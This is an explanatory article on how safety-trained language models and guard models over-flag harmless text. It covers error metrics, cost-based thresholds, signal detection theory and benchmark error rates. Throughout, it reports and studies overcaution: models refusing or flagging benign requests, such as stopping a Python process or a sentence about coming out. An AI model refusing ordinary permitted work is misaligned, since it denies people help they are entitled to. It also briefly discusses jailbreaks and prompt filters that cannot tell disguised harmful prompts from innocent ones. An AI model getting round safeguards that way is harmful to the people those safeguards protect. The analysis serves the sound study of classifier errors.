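# Over-flagging by safety-trained classifiers: the evidence and the causes

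## What the classifiers do and how their errors are counted

A harm classifier labels a piece of text as harmful or harmless. Social platforms run these classifiers on posts and messages, and AI companies run them on what people type into a chatbot and what the chatbot writes back. Markov, Zhang and colleagues write in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (2022) that developers also use them to filter training text for new models. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, now do much of this classification. Most of them have had safety training, which is fine-tuning and reinforcement learning meant to stop a model from producing or assisting with harmful content.

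A classifier can make two kinds of error. It can flag a harmless text, which silences the writer and gives human reviewers more work, or it can miss a harmful text, which it is meant to catch. Over-flagging means marking harmless content as harmful much more often than missing harmful content, and researchers often trace it to safety training.

### Three kinds of classifier

The simplest method is to ask a general-purpose chat model whether a text is harmful. The model hasn't been trained for this particular job, so its answer comes from its general training, including safety training. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026), a benchmark of language models as content moderators, presented each item as a two-option question, with (A) for flagging the content and (B) for leaving it alone. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word, so Hu read off the probabilities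 of the two letters and rescaled them to sum to one. The probability of (A) then serves as a score. Taking the likelier letter as the answer sets the threshold at one half, but an operator who is more concerned about missing harmful content than about false flags could set a lower threshold.

A guard model is a language model trained only to classify. *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark for reasoning models, describes guard models that take a user's prompt or a chatbot's response, judge it against a list of risk categories and return a label such as "safe" or "unsafe". Some also name the category, and some accept categories that the user writes. Alibaba built one of them, Octopus, by fine-tuning the general model Qwen2.5 on prompts and responses in two languages. If a guard's list omits a category such as medical misinformation, the guard will pass that content, which counts as a miss on a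 test set that includes the category.

When an assistant refuses a request, it is in effect classifying the request as harmful, even if no one set it up as a classifier. An over-refusal, meaning the refusal of a harmless request, is therefore a false positive. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) treat refusals as classifications in *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models*. They gave a large set of queries to a model they considered safe, recorded a 1 for each refusal and a 0 for each answer, and trained a small separate classifier on the results.

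The terms for classifier errors fit assistants' replies a little loosely. *XSTEST* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), a test suite for exaggerated caution, needed a "partial refusal" category for replies that mix declining with answering. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) sorts replies into refusals, safe compliance and unsafe compliance. Its over-refusal rate, the share of benign prompts that a model refuses, is effectively a false-positive rate. Its harmful-compliance rate counts only the toxic prompts that drew unsafe output, whereas a miss rate counts every toxic prompt the model answered. If an assistant answers a toxic prompt by arguing with its premise, for instance, that counts as a miss but not as harmful compliance. The harmful-compliance rate therefore can't exceed the miss rate on the same prompts, and it may be well below it.

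### How developers train them

Developers start with a base model, which has learned from a very large body of text to continue any text it is given. Nathan Lambert's RLHF Book (2026), a textbook on the later stages of training, describes the standard method for turning a base model into an assistant.

Supervised fine-tuning continues the same next-word prediction on a chosen set of examples, each pairing a request with a good reply. In safety training, some of the requests are harmful, and the good reply to those is a refusal.

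A reward model is a language model, usually a copy of the fine-tuned one, that developers train on people's choices between alternative replies. It takes a reply and returns a number, which should be higher the more a person would like the reply.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses that number to train the assistant. The assistant writes many replies to each prompt, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. Because the score only approximates what people want, optimising for it too much can make the assistant worse. In early 2023, RLHF was most of what developers did after pretraining, but it is now one part of a longer sequence.

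### The four cells

Suppose a classifier screens 100,000 messages in a day, of which 1,000 are harmful. It flags 95% of the harmful messages and 10% of the harmless ones. Every message falls into one of four cells.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 950 (true positives) | 9,900 (false positives) | 10,850 |
| Not flagged | 50 (false negatives) | 89,100 (true negatives) | 89,150 |
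| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

Four of the usual measures each use only one column. Recall is the share of harmful items that the classifier flags, here 950 of 1,000, or 95%. The miss rate is the share of harmful items it doesn't flag, 5%. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless items it flags, here 9,900 of 99,000, or 10%. Specificity is the share of harmless items it doesn't flag, 90%.

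Precision is calculated along the top row instead. It is the share of flagged items that are harmful, here 950 of 10,850, or about 9%. Even with 95% recall and 90% specificity, then, about ten out of eleven flags are wrong. This happens because the base rate, the share of all items that are harmful, is only 1%. The 10% of harmless items that are wrongly flagged therefore far outnumber the 95% of harmful items that are caught.

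If the FPR falls to 0.5% with everything else unchanged, the classifier makes 495 false flags instead of 9,900, and precision rises to 66%. If instead recall goes up to a perfect 100% and the FPR stays at 10%, precision creeps from 8.8% to 9.2%. Writing b for the base rate, R for recall and F for the false-positive rate, the general rule is

precision = bR / (bR + (1 − b)F)

and when b is small the second term in the denominator swamps the first unless F is small too. The next table gives the precision of a classifier with 95% recall at four base rates.

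| Base rate | Precision at FPR 10% | Precision at FPR 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 16% |
| 1% | 9% | 66% |
| 10% | 51% | 95% |
| 50% | 90% | 99% |

This is an old problem in other fields. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) analyzed it for software that monitors computer logs for break-ins. The example system writes a million records a day, about 20 of them from real intrusions. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need an FPR of around one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At the same FPR, a detector that caught only 70% of intrusions would lower that share to 58%. Axelsson concluded that the FPR is the limiting factor for such systems, and expected that staff who saw mostly false alarms would soon ignore the real ones too.

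Harmful messages are usually more common than break-ins, but the base rate varies widely by type of harm. *Thoughts on child safety on commodity platforms* (2022) contrasts abusive accounts in general, which make up roughly 5% of a platform's accounts, with those of child sexual abuse offenders, which are probably rarer by orders of magnitude. A detector with error rates low enough for finding abusive accounts in general could be nearly useless for finding these offenders.

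Test sets seldom have the same share of harmful items as real traffic. Many hold harmful and harmless items in about equal numbers, and on such a set the classifier with the 10% FPR has a precision of 90%. *SITO* (Tuzhykov, 2026), a test of a commercial text-safety service that was funded by a contractor of the service's vendor, recomputes precision for assumed base rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. That is the right correction, but the FPR itself also depends on which harmless items are in the test. Most of the harmless messages in SITO share their topic and vocabulary with the harmful ones (a bank's genuine fraud warning, a real job offer), and a classifier will probably flag more of those than of messages about lunch. An FPR from a deliberately hard test is therefore likely to overstate the rate on ordinary traffic, though it may understate the rate on a platform where everyone talks about money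 or dating.

On live traffic, false positives are much easier to count than misses. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023), which asks how auditors could check platforms under the European Union's content law, points out that estimating precision requires only labeling a random sample of flagged items. Misses have to be found among all the items the classifier let through. In the example, 50 of the 89,150 unflagged messages are misses, so a reviewer would read about 1,800 messages to find one. Estimating the number of misses with a standard error of a tenth of that number takes about 100 misses, which means reading some 178,000 messages, more than the whole day's stream. A platform may therefore know fairly well how often its flags are wrong but have little idea how much it misses.

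### What a single score hides

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is the most familiar measure, but it is a poor one here because a program that flags nothing would score higher than the classifier in the example. The program would be 99% accurate on the same stream, compared with 90% for the classifier.

Balancing the test set fixes that problem, but two classifiers can still have the same accuracy when few operators would be indifferent between them. On a test set of 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless messages, suppose classifier A misses 50 harmful messages and wrongly flags 350 harmless ones, while classifier B misses 350 and wrongly flags 50. Both make 400 errors, so both are 80% accurate. On the stream of 100,000 messages with 1% harmful, A would flag 35,600 messages and miss 50 harmful ones, while B would flag 5,600 and miss 350.

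F1, the other common summary, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. It equals twice the true positives divided by the sum of twice the true positives, the false positives and the false negatives. Because the two kinds of error are added together, F1 cannot show which kind a classifier makes. On the balanced set it also favours flagging: A gets 0.83 and B gets 0.76, while a program that flags everything gets 0.67 and one that flags nothing gets zero. Some benchmarks use macro-F1, which computes F1 once with "harmful" as the class to find and once with "harmless", and averages the two. This removes the advantage for flagging, but A and B now both score 0.80, so the score no longer distinguishes over-flagging from under-flagging. Hu ranks models by macro-F1 but also reports the FPR and the miss rate, and subtracts the miss rate from the FPR to get a score that is positive for a model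 that over-flags.

A test set that contains only harmful items is worse still, because no false positive can occur and a program that flags everything gets perfect recall, precision and accuracy. This problem arises in research on jailbreaks, the prompts people devise to get around a model's safety training. The standard measure there is a miss rate called the attack success rate, which Chen and colleagues define as the proportion of malicious inputs that the model fails to refuse. An assistant that refused every request would score zero, the best possible result, but would be, as Röttger and colleagues put it, "perfectly harmless but also completely useless". They also note that an assistant that complies with everything would get full marks on a set of safe prompts, so they added unsafe prompts to theirs.

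### The claim and two explanations

Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, state that safety training often makes assistants behave better on harmful prompts but refuse more harmless ones. For chat models used as labellers and for guard models, the equivalent claim, in terms of the four cells, is that safety training produces high recall and poor specificity. This combines two claims. The first is that these classifiers err towards flagging, which a table of error rates can settle for any given model and test set. The second is that safety training causes this error, and testing it requires comparing models that differ in their safety training and in as little else as possible, since the wording of the question or the weakness of the model could also cause over-flagging.

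If the causal claim holds, one explanation is that the asymmetry is a side effect of catching harm. Some harmful texts closely resemble harmless ones, so a classifier that must catch nearly all the harmful ones will also flag some harmless ones. That may be the right choice when misses do more damage than false flags. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) reports a pattern consistent with this explanation. Across all its training set-ups, helpfulness fell as safety rose, with one accounting for about three quarters of the variation in the other (R² = 0.77), and no set-up clearly improved both. But the training data included models that scored high on both, using fairly simple strategies such as gathering information first and then offering the user options. The tasks therefore allowed a better combination than training produced, which makes the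 result weaker support for an unavoidable tradeoff than the correlation alone suggests.

The rival explanation is that over-flagging is an artifact of the particular data and rewards that developers used. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the stock example of a question about how to kill a Python process (stop a running program). If "kill" appears in the training data mostly in requests that the model should refuse, the model can learn to refuse requests that contain the word. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) makes the more general point that training raises the probability of refusal on harmful prompts, and the model may also learn to refuse prompts just outside that set. Rewards could also cause over-flagging. A reward based only on whether the answer is safe gives a refusal the highest score, and Kim and Kumar mix harmless prompts into training, with a reward for helpfulness, to keep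 their model from collapsing into refusal.

If the tradeoff is unavoidable, any change that lowers the FPR should raise the miss rate, whatever the training data. If over-flagging is an artifact of training, better data or a better reward should lower the FPR and leave the miss rate about the same. Both explanations could be partly right. Some false positives may be unavoidable because harmful and harmless texts overlap, and the rest may result from how developers trained the model.

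Hu tested models as labellers, and Al Hasan and Biswas tested them as assistants. Both studies found that some models lean towards flagging or refusing and others lean towards letting harm through.

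## When flagging too much is the right decision

If a miss does far more damage than a false positive, flagging many harmless messages can be the best policy. Decision theory makes this argument precise and provides a way to calculate how many false positives are worth accepting.

### The cost-based threshold

Let a false positive cost C_FP and a miss cost C_miss, in any common unit, and suppose that correct verdicts cost nothing. A message has a probability p of being harmful. Flagging it is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost of flagging is (1 − p)C_FP. The expected cost of letting it through is pC_miss. Flagging is therefore cheaper when pC_miss is greater than (1 − p)C_FP, which rearranges to

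p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_miss)

If missing a harmful message is as bad as flagging a harmless one, an operator should flag messages that are more than 50% likely to be harmful. The threshold falls to 10% if a miss is nine times as bad, and to 1 in 1,001 if it is 1,000 times as bad. In that last case, the operator should flag even a message that is 99.8% likely to be harmless.

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives this threshold from the principle that the right prediction is the one with the lowest expected cost. It can therefore be right to act as if something were true even when it is probably false. Elkan's example is a bank that refuses a large credit card transaction that is most likely legitimate. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs, so doubling both leaves it unchanged. If false positives cost nothing, as under a training reward that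 counts only safety, the threshold drops to zero and the best policy is to flag everything.

Elkan's full formula also allows for correct verdicts that have a cost. Suppose human reviewers check every flag, and their time is the only cost of flagging. A correct flag then costs as much as a wrong one, and the threshold becomes the cost of a review divided by the cost of a miss. Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, uses the same ratio to explain why pain, vomiting and panic so often occur when there is no danger. If running away burns 100 calories and a lion attack does harm equivalent to losing 10,000, it is worth running from any noise with at least a 1% chance of being a lion. The overall share of false alarms should be lower than the 99% Nesse concludes, because that figure holds only for noises right at the threshold, and some noises will be much more likely to be a lion.

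The rule also needs well-calibrated probabilities. *Sample Complexity and Decision-Theoretic Guarantees for Bayesian Model Averaging over Decision Trees* (2026) gives an example from medical screening, in which a missed case is treated as twice as bad as a false alarm, so the threshold is one third. One group of patients has a true risk of 40%, so the screen should flag them. The paper's overconfident model, which pushes probabilities towards zero and one, puts their risk at 23%. The screen therefore doesn't flag them, even with the threshold lowered from one half to one third.

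### Discriminability and criterion

The cost rule fixes the threshold, but the number of false positives also depends on how well the classifier separates harmful texts from harmless ones. Signal detection theory measures the threshold and this separation independently. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives the formulas for the simplest version, in which the scores of harmless texts form a bell curve and the scores of harmful texts form another of the same width further to the right. The classifier flags every text that scores above the threshold.

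Discriminability, written d', is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the distance from the midpoint between the peaks to the threshold, and it is negative when the classifier leans towards flagging. Both follow from the recall H and the false-positive rate FA (psychologists call it the false-alarm rate):

d' = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½[z(H) + z(FA)]

Here z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.95) is about 1.64. The classifier in the earlier four-cell example, with 95% recall and a 10% FPR, has a d' of about 2.9 and a c of about −0.18.

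Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, compares two imaginary people taking a memory test. The first correctly recognizes 84% of the faces shown earlier and mistakes 16% of the new faces for old ones. For the second person, those figures are 98% and 50%. Averaged over old and new faces, the first person is right 84% of the time and the second only 74%, yet both are equally able to tell old faces from new (d' = 2). The second is just more willing to say a face is old (c = −1, compared with 0 for the first).

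A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the FPR at every threshold. Wixted's two people are at different points on the same curve. Changing the threshold moves a classifier along its curve, while a higher d' gives it a different curve, closer to the corner where recall is 100% and the FPR is zero. Stanislaw and Todorov write that the hit rate can rise while false alarms fall only if the distributions overlap less.

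The best point on the curve depends on the costs and on the base rate, π. Lowering the threshold a little raises both recall and the FPR. It is worth doing as long as the gain in recall, divided by the rise in the FPR, is greater than

β = (1 − π)C_FP / (πC_miss)

so the best threshold is where the slope of the ROC curve equals β. For two bell curves of equal width, the slope at any threshold is the height of the harmful curve divided by the height of the harmless one, and the logarithm of that ratio is c times d'. The optimal criterion is therefore c = ln β / d'. Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues (2015), in *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives*, describe the same optimum as the criterion with the highest expected value, given the base rate, the payoffs and the overlap.

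### A worked example

Suppose that 1% of messages are harmful and that a miss does 1,000 times as much harm as a false positive. Then β is 99/1,000, or 0.099, so one extra percentage point of recall is worth about ten extra points of FPR. For a classifier with a d' of 2, the optimal c is the natural logarithm of β divided by d', which is −2.31/2, or −1.16. The midpoint is one standard deviation above the average harmless score, so the threshold is 0.16 standard deviations below that average, and the classifier flags 56% of harmless messages.

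With a d' of 3 the optimal FPR is 23%, and with a d' of 4 it is 8%. On the stream of 100,000 messages used earlier, false flags fall from about 55,600 to 23,100 and then to 7,700. Misses fall from 16 to 12 and then to 5. Even at a d' of 4, nearly nine flags in ten are wrong, but this policy still has the lowest total loss under the weights assumed here for misses and false flags.

The next table gives the optimal FPR and miss rate for this cost ratio and two lower ones, all at a base rate of 1%.

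| Cost of a miss, in false positives | d' = 2 | d' = 3 | d' = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | FPR 1.6%, misses 56% | FPR 1.2%, misses 23% | FPR 0.5%, misses 8% |
| 100 | FPR 16%, misses 16% | FPR 7%, misses 7% | FPR 2%, misses 2% |
| 1,000 | FPR 56%, misses 1.6% | FPR 23%, misses 1.2% | FPR 8%, misses 0.5% |

When a miss is 10 times as bad as a false positive, the best policy has a higher miss rate than FPR, and a classifier with a d' of 2 should let more than half of the harmful messages through. The two error rates are equal under the best policy when a miss is (1 − π)/π times as bad as a false positive, which is 99 times at a base rate of 1% and 19 times at 5%. An FPR above the miss rate is therefore justified only if misses are worse than false positives by a larger factor than the one by which harmless messages outnumber harmful ones.

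Solving the same formula for the cost ratio gives the value at which a classifier's observed error rates would be optimal, which is (1 − π)/π multiplied by e^(−cd'). For the classifier with 95% recall and a 10% FPR, at a 1% base rate, the ratio is about 170, meaning a miss is about 170 times as bad as a false positive. An operator who thinks that figure is far too high or far too low should move the threshold.

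### Training on balanced data

A classifier can also lean towards flagging because of the mix of examples in its training data, without anyone having compared the harm of false alarms with the harm of misses. If half of the training examples are harmful, the classifier learns probabilities that are right for a setting where half of all texts are harmful. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a text is harmful are the odds before anyone reads it multiplied by the strength of the evidence in the text. The starting odds are 1 to 1 in the training set but 1 to 99 on a stream where 1% of texts are harmful. The classifier's odds on that stream are therefore 99 times too high, and its log-odds are too high by ln 99, or about 4.6.

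Elkan gives the general formula for correcting this. At a base rate of 1%, a score of 50% from such a classifier means a 1% probability of harm, a score of 90% means about 8%, and a score of 99% means 50%. An operator who leaves the threshold at 50% therefore flags everything with at least a 1% chance of being harmful, which is the right policy only if a miss is 99 times as bad as a false positive.

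An operator can also allow for the same concern twice. One who wants a cost ratio of 1,000 and knows the cost rule might set the threshold at 1 in 1,001. Applied to uncorrected scores, that threshold is right for a cost ratio of 99,000, and a classifier with a d' of 3 would flag 79% of harmless messages instead of 23%. For the intended ratio of 1,000, the threshold on uncorrected scores should be about 0.09.

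Elkan also proves that changing the mix of training examples can have the same effect as changing how seriously each kind of error is treated. For a learning method whose default threshold is one half, keeping only a tenth of the harmless examples is equivalent, in theory, to treating a miss as ten times as serious. A developer who collects many harmful examples and few harmless ones may therefore end up with a classifier that looks deliberately cautious. Elkan nevertheless recommends training on the unaltered data and setting the threshold afterwards, having found that rebalancing had little effect on the standard Bayesian and decision-tree methods of the time.

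The correction works only if the base rate is the only difference between training and use. Harmful and harmless texts in the training set must each resemble their counterparts on the platform. If a developer fills the harmless half with easy examples, subtracting 4.6 from the log-odds won't fix the scores of difficult harmless texts.

Not all real classifiers behave as this account suggests. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a safety benchmark for Southeast Asian languages and cultures, notes that developers typically run guard models at a threshold of 0.5. Two guards, ShieldGemma 9B and LlamaGuard-3 8B, had their highest F1 at a threshold of around 0.1, so by that measure they flagged too little at the default. A chat model in the same comparison, Gemma-3-it 27B, had higher recall than precision, and its results changed little as the threshold moved. This could happen if nearly all of its scores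 were close to zero or one, which would leave an operator with no useful threshold to choose.

### Overlap in the texts and overlap in the scores

All the calculations so far assume a fixed d'. Whether over-flagging is unavoidable depends largely on why the scores for harmful and harmless texts overlap. No classifier can separate the texts if they really are alike, but if the overlap comes from a weakness in the classifier, a better one would have fewer false positives at the same miss rate.

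Several formal results concern the first possibility. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) studies safeguards that check an AI agent's actions before they happen. Ray uses a classical theorem to show that the information available to a rule limits how good its tradeoff between false blocks and misses can be, though more information can improve that tradeoff. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) argues that overlap limits any classifier's performance in a way that no training or architecture can remove. Its proof covers gates that accept or reject changes to a self-improving system, so extending it to content filters would take further argument.

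Adversaries can deliberately create overlap by making harmful requests look innocent. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove under cryptographic assumptions that, for some language models, certain harmful prompts can't be distinguished from innocent ones by any prompt filter that runs much faster than the model. For those prompts, such a filter's d' is effectively zero, so it can catch them only by blocking innocent prompts at about the same rate. The result shows that such models can exist, though Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the ones they construct may behave in contrived ways. This is a good reason not to rely on filters alone against a determined attacker, but it doesn't justify refusing an ordinary question about killing a Python process.

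Ambiguous requests are a more everyday case. Two people can type the same words with different intentions, and *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent* (2026) notes that the text alone can't show which one means harm. The paper doesn't claim that stopping malicious requests necessarily means blocking benign ones. A filter designed for these ambiguous requests blocked many of them, but the experiments didn't measure how many benign requests it would also block. An assistant can also give a limited answer that helps the honest user but omits whatever would help the malicious one, an option the cost rule leaves out.

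Error rates from Hu's benchmark support the second possibility, that the classifier is at fault. Two chat models of similar size, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Google's Gemma-2-9B, missed almost the same share of harmful items, 7.7% and 7.5%, but Llama flagged 85% of the harmless items and Gemma flagged 27%. Both models read the same texts, so more than two thirds of Llama's false positives can't be blamed on overlap in the texts.

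The signal detection formulas give a d' of about 0.4 for Llama and 2.0 for Gemma, though these figures are rough because Hu's rates are averages over seven test sets. At a base rate of 1%, Llama's threshold would be optimal if a miss were about 160 times as bad as a false alarm, and Gemma's if it were about 230 times as bad. By that measure, Llama is less cautious. Its c is much lower (−1.2 against −0.4), but a classifier that separates harmful from harmless inputs poorly has to flag much more readily to catch the same amount of harm. A very negative c is therefore weak evidence of excessive caution unless d' is also known. The comparison can't show whether safety training lowered Llama's d', since the two models differ in many other ways.

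Developers and operators can change the criterion more easily than d'. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) found this pattern when they varied assistants' instructions.

The bell curves are also a simplification. Stanislaw and Todorov call the assumption of equal widths particularly suspect, and when it fails, d' changes with the threshold. When a miss is much worse than a false flag, the optimal FPR depends on the far tail of the harmful scores, and a small departure from the bell shape there can change it a great deal. An operator who has the scores can avoid the problem by plotting the actual ROC curve and finding the point with the lowest expected loss.

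### Disagreement about the labels

Label errors also limit how high measured d' can go. If 5% of the labels in each class are wrong, a classifier that judges every text correctly will appear to have 95% recall and a 5% FPR, which gives a d' of 3.3. For a measured d' of 4, the classifier can disagree with at most about 2.3% of the labels in each class.

Hu had two recent language models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, relabel 150 items from the benchmark. Their agreement with the existing labels was 0.89 and 0.87, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On a balanced sample, that means disagreeing with about 6% of the labels. If the disagreements were split evenly between the two classes, the models' d' would be between 3.0 and 3.2, and the optimal FPR at a cost ratio of 1,000 would be around 20%. Some of those false positives would be correctly flagged texts with wrong labels.

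People disagree far more about ambiguous requests. In a user study of seven such requests for *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent*, the share of participants inclined to refuse ranged from 13% to 73% depending on the request, and at least 18% were neutral or unsure about each one. When classifiers are tested on requests like these, part of the measured error rate depends on whose opinion was used as the label.

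### The missing cost ratio

Applying the cost argument requires a number for C_miss/C_FP. *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (2026) calls a miss "a critical failure" and a false positive "a utility loss". These common descriptions rank the two errors but don't give a ratio, and the earlier table shows that ratios of 10 and 1,000 lead to opposite policies. The ratio should also differ between harms. Missing an insult might be ten times as bad as blocking a harmless joke, while missing instructions for a weapon might be a million times as bad as refusing a chemistry student. If so, a single threshold would be wrong for at least one of these harms.

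Hu compares models by their expected cost per message, (1 − π) times the FPR plus πλ times the miss rate, where π is the share of messages that are harmful and λ is the cost of a miss relative to a false positive. OLMo-2-7B, which misses 54% of harmful items but has a low FPR, has the lowest expected cost when at most 5% of content is harmful, though higher values of λ favour models that miss less. In the worked example, where π is 1% and λ is 1,000, flagging every message has an expected cost of 0.99, lower than that of any of the nine general-purpose models in the benchmark at their default settings. Gemma-2-9B has the lowest of the nine, at 1.02.

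Few operators would accept that conclusion. Those who don't would have to move the thresholds, unless they don't really believe that a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false flag. Gemma, as tested, does less harm overall than flagging everything or flagging nothing if a miss is between about 29 and 960 times as bad as a false flag. For Llama, the range is only about 91 to 195. Both ranges depend on error rates in real traffic matching those on Hu's test sets.

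How much harm a false positive does also depends on what happens after the flag. Stanislaw and Todorov describe how radiologists learned to examine all their images with a low threshold and then re-examine the positive ones with a high one. With this second check, a false positive in the first round takes only some extra reading time. When the classifier blocks the message outright, all the harm falls on the user. Some developers accept this deliberately, as Anthropic does by blocking a safety margin of content that is very likely benign.

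Each false positive can also do more harm as they accumulate. *Smoke Alarms for Informal Settlements*, a report on a large rollout of alarms in Cape Town, describes nuisance alarms, often set off by cooking, that became more frequent over time. Residents grew less sensitive to the alarms, and many households took them down. A household without an alarm gets no warning of any fire, so the false positives eventually caused the error they were supposed to prevent. Something similar would happen if a moderation team stopped reading its queue carefully, or if a user moved to a less guarded chatbot. The simple formula gives each error a fixed weight, so it understates the harm of heavy flagging.

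### Which harmless texts get flagged

The optimal FPR is an average over all harmless texts. A rate of 23% could mean that everyone occasionally has a message blocked, or that people who write about their religion, illness or sexuality have most of theirs blocked. If every false positive has the same weight, the formula doesn't distinguish between the two cases. An operator who thinks the second is worse has to weight the false positives accordingly.

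Even under this rule, a classifier should flag only texts whose probability of harm is above the threshold. Hu gives the example of a harmless sentence about coming out to one's parents, which Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B flagged but Gemma-2-9B did not. Even if missing a harmful text were 1,000 times as bad as flagging a harmless one, flagging that sentence would be justified only if at least about one in a thousand sentences like it were harmful.

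## Tests of chat models as content labellers

Researchers test which way a chat model errs by giving it texts that people have already labelled, then counting the harmless texts it flags and the harmful ones it misses. Hu tested nine general-purpose models this way, using one standard prompt and about 200 items, half of them harmful, from each of seven existing test sets. The items include requests to chatbots, chatbot replies, Reddit conversations, statements about social groups and short descriptions of right and wrong conduct.

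### Error rates on a shared set of items

The table lists the models from most biased towards flagging to most biased against it. The last two columns show discriminability (d') and criterion (c), calculated from Hu's average error rates.

| Model | FPR | Miss rate | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 85% | 8% | 0.4 | −1.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 40% | 10% | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 27% | 8% | 2.0 | −0.4 |
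| Qwen2.5-32B | 19% | 9% | 2.3 | −0.2 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 17% | 21% | 1.8 | +0.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15% | 26% | 1.7 | +0.2 |
| gpt-5.4-mini | 10% | 19% | 2.2 | +0.2 |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 6% | 25% | 2.3 | +0.5 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 10% | 54% | 1.2 | +0.7 |

Four of the nine models wrongly flag harmless items at a higher rate than they miss harmful ones. The other five, including both of OpenAI's, do the opposite.

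Llama's low threshold explains only part of its poor result. If every model's threshold were at the midpoint between harmful and harmless scores, Llama would still get 42% of each class wrong, compared with 28% for OLMo and 14% for gpt-5.4-mini. OLMo also separates the classes rather badly, but its threshold is so high that most of its errors are misses.

For the five models in Hu's main ranking, the direction of the error stayed the same when Hu halved the samples or left out any one test set. But the direction can change between test sets for a single model. On ToxiGen, a set of statements about social groups, Mistral flagged 61% of the harmless statements and missed none of the harmful ones. On BeaverTails, a set of exchanges with a chatbot, it flagged 22% of the harmless items and missed 38% of the harmful ones.

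Testing only on XSTest, a test suite for exaggerated caution, would suggest that almost every model over-flags. Of the six open models that Hu tested most fully, five flagged every harmful prompt in the suite, but they also flagged between 21% and 97% of the harmless ones.

### The order and wording of the question

Hu retested four models on three of the test sets with the answer letters swapped, so that (B) meant "flag". Llama's average FPR on those sets fell from 88% to 37%, while its miss rate rose only from 7% to 11%. On WildGuard, which includes adversarial prompts, both error rates fell, which a change in threshold alone can't cause. Llama had apparently been answering (A) much of the time regardless of the text, and the swap raised its d' on the three sets from about 0.3 to 1.6. It still over-flagged on all three, so its bias toward flagging is probably real, but the size of that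 bias depends heavily on which letter means "flag".

For Gemma and OLMo, swapping the letters even reversed the direction in four of six cases. On the descriptions of conduct, the share of harmless items that OLMo flagged rose from 3% to 73%. Rewording the instruction while keeping the letters in place had less effect. It preserved the direction in 11 of 12 cases, though it cut Llama's false positive rate on XSTest from 97% to 49%.

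The swap also complicates the most encouraging comparison in the table, which is between ordinary Llama and R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a version that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained on written-out reasoning from a larger model. Hu let R1-Distill-Llama-8B reason before it answered. Its FPR is 17%, compared with 85% for ordinary Llama, and its d' is 1.8 instead of 0.4. Its miss rate is higher, at 21% instead of 8%. Much of the gain in d' may come from no longer answering (A) by default rather than from better judgment, because ordinary Llama reached a d' of 1.6 on three of the sets once the letters were swapped.

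### Ordinary posts and difficult ones

Most of the open models in Hu's test date from 2024 or earlier. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones on posts from the social network Bluesky. Members of the team labelled 4,000 posts, including any images, according to Bluesky's rules. A quarter of the posts were a random sample of everything on the network, and 2.7% of that sample broke the rules. Another quarter came from verified organisations such as universities and news media. The rest were posts that Bluesky's own moderation system had labelled, and unlabelled posts that closely resembled them.

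The paper gives precision and recall for each group. These figures and the share of unsafe posts imply the following approximate error rates for two models that had Bluesky's full policy in the prompt.

| Posts | Unsafe | Gemini 3.5: FPR | Gemini 3.5: misses | GPT-5.6: FPR | GPT-5.6: misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified organisations | 0% | 0% | – | 0% | – |
| Random sample | 2.7% | 1.5% | 33% | 3.6% | 42% |
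| Similar to moderated posts | 35% | 12% | 13% | 18% | 14% |
| Already moderated | 84% | 68% | 3% | 75% | 2% |

With the same instructions, each model under-flags on random posts and over-flags heavily on posts that Bluesky had already moderated. The harmless posts in the moderated group are unusually hard to classify, since Bluesky's system had already labelled each one. The research team may also have judged some of them more leniently than Bluesky's moderators did. The miss rates on random posts are rough because only 27 of those posts were unsafe.

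The random sample is the closest to an operator's ordinary traffic. In that sample, 45% of Gemini's flags and 69% of GPT-5.6's were wrong, although both models had a false positive rate below 4%. The low base rate of content that should be flagged is enough to produce such high shares of wrong flags.

The models flagged far more content when the prompt contained only the names and definitions of the forbidden categories. Adding the detailed rules, which include exceptions, roughly halved the flagging rates and brought the best open models close to the human rate. Some over-flagging in tests with a one-line question may therefore occur because the prompt doesn't include rules on what to allow.

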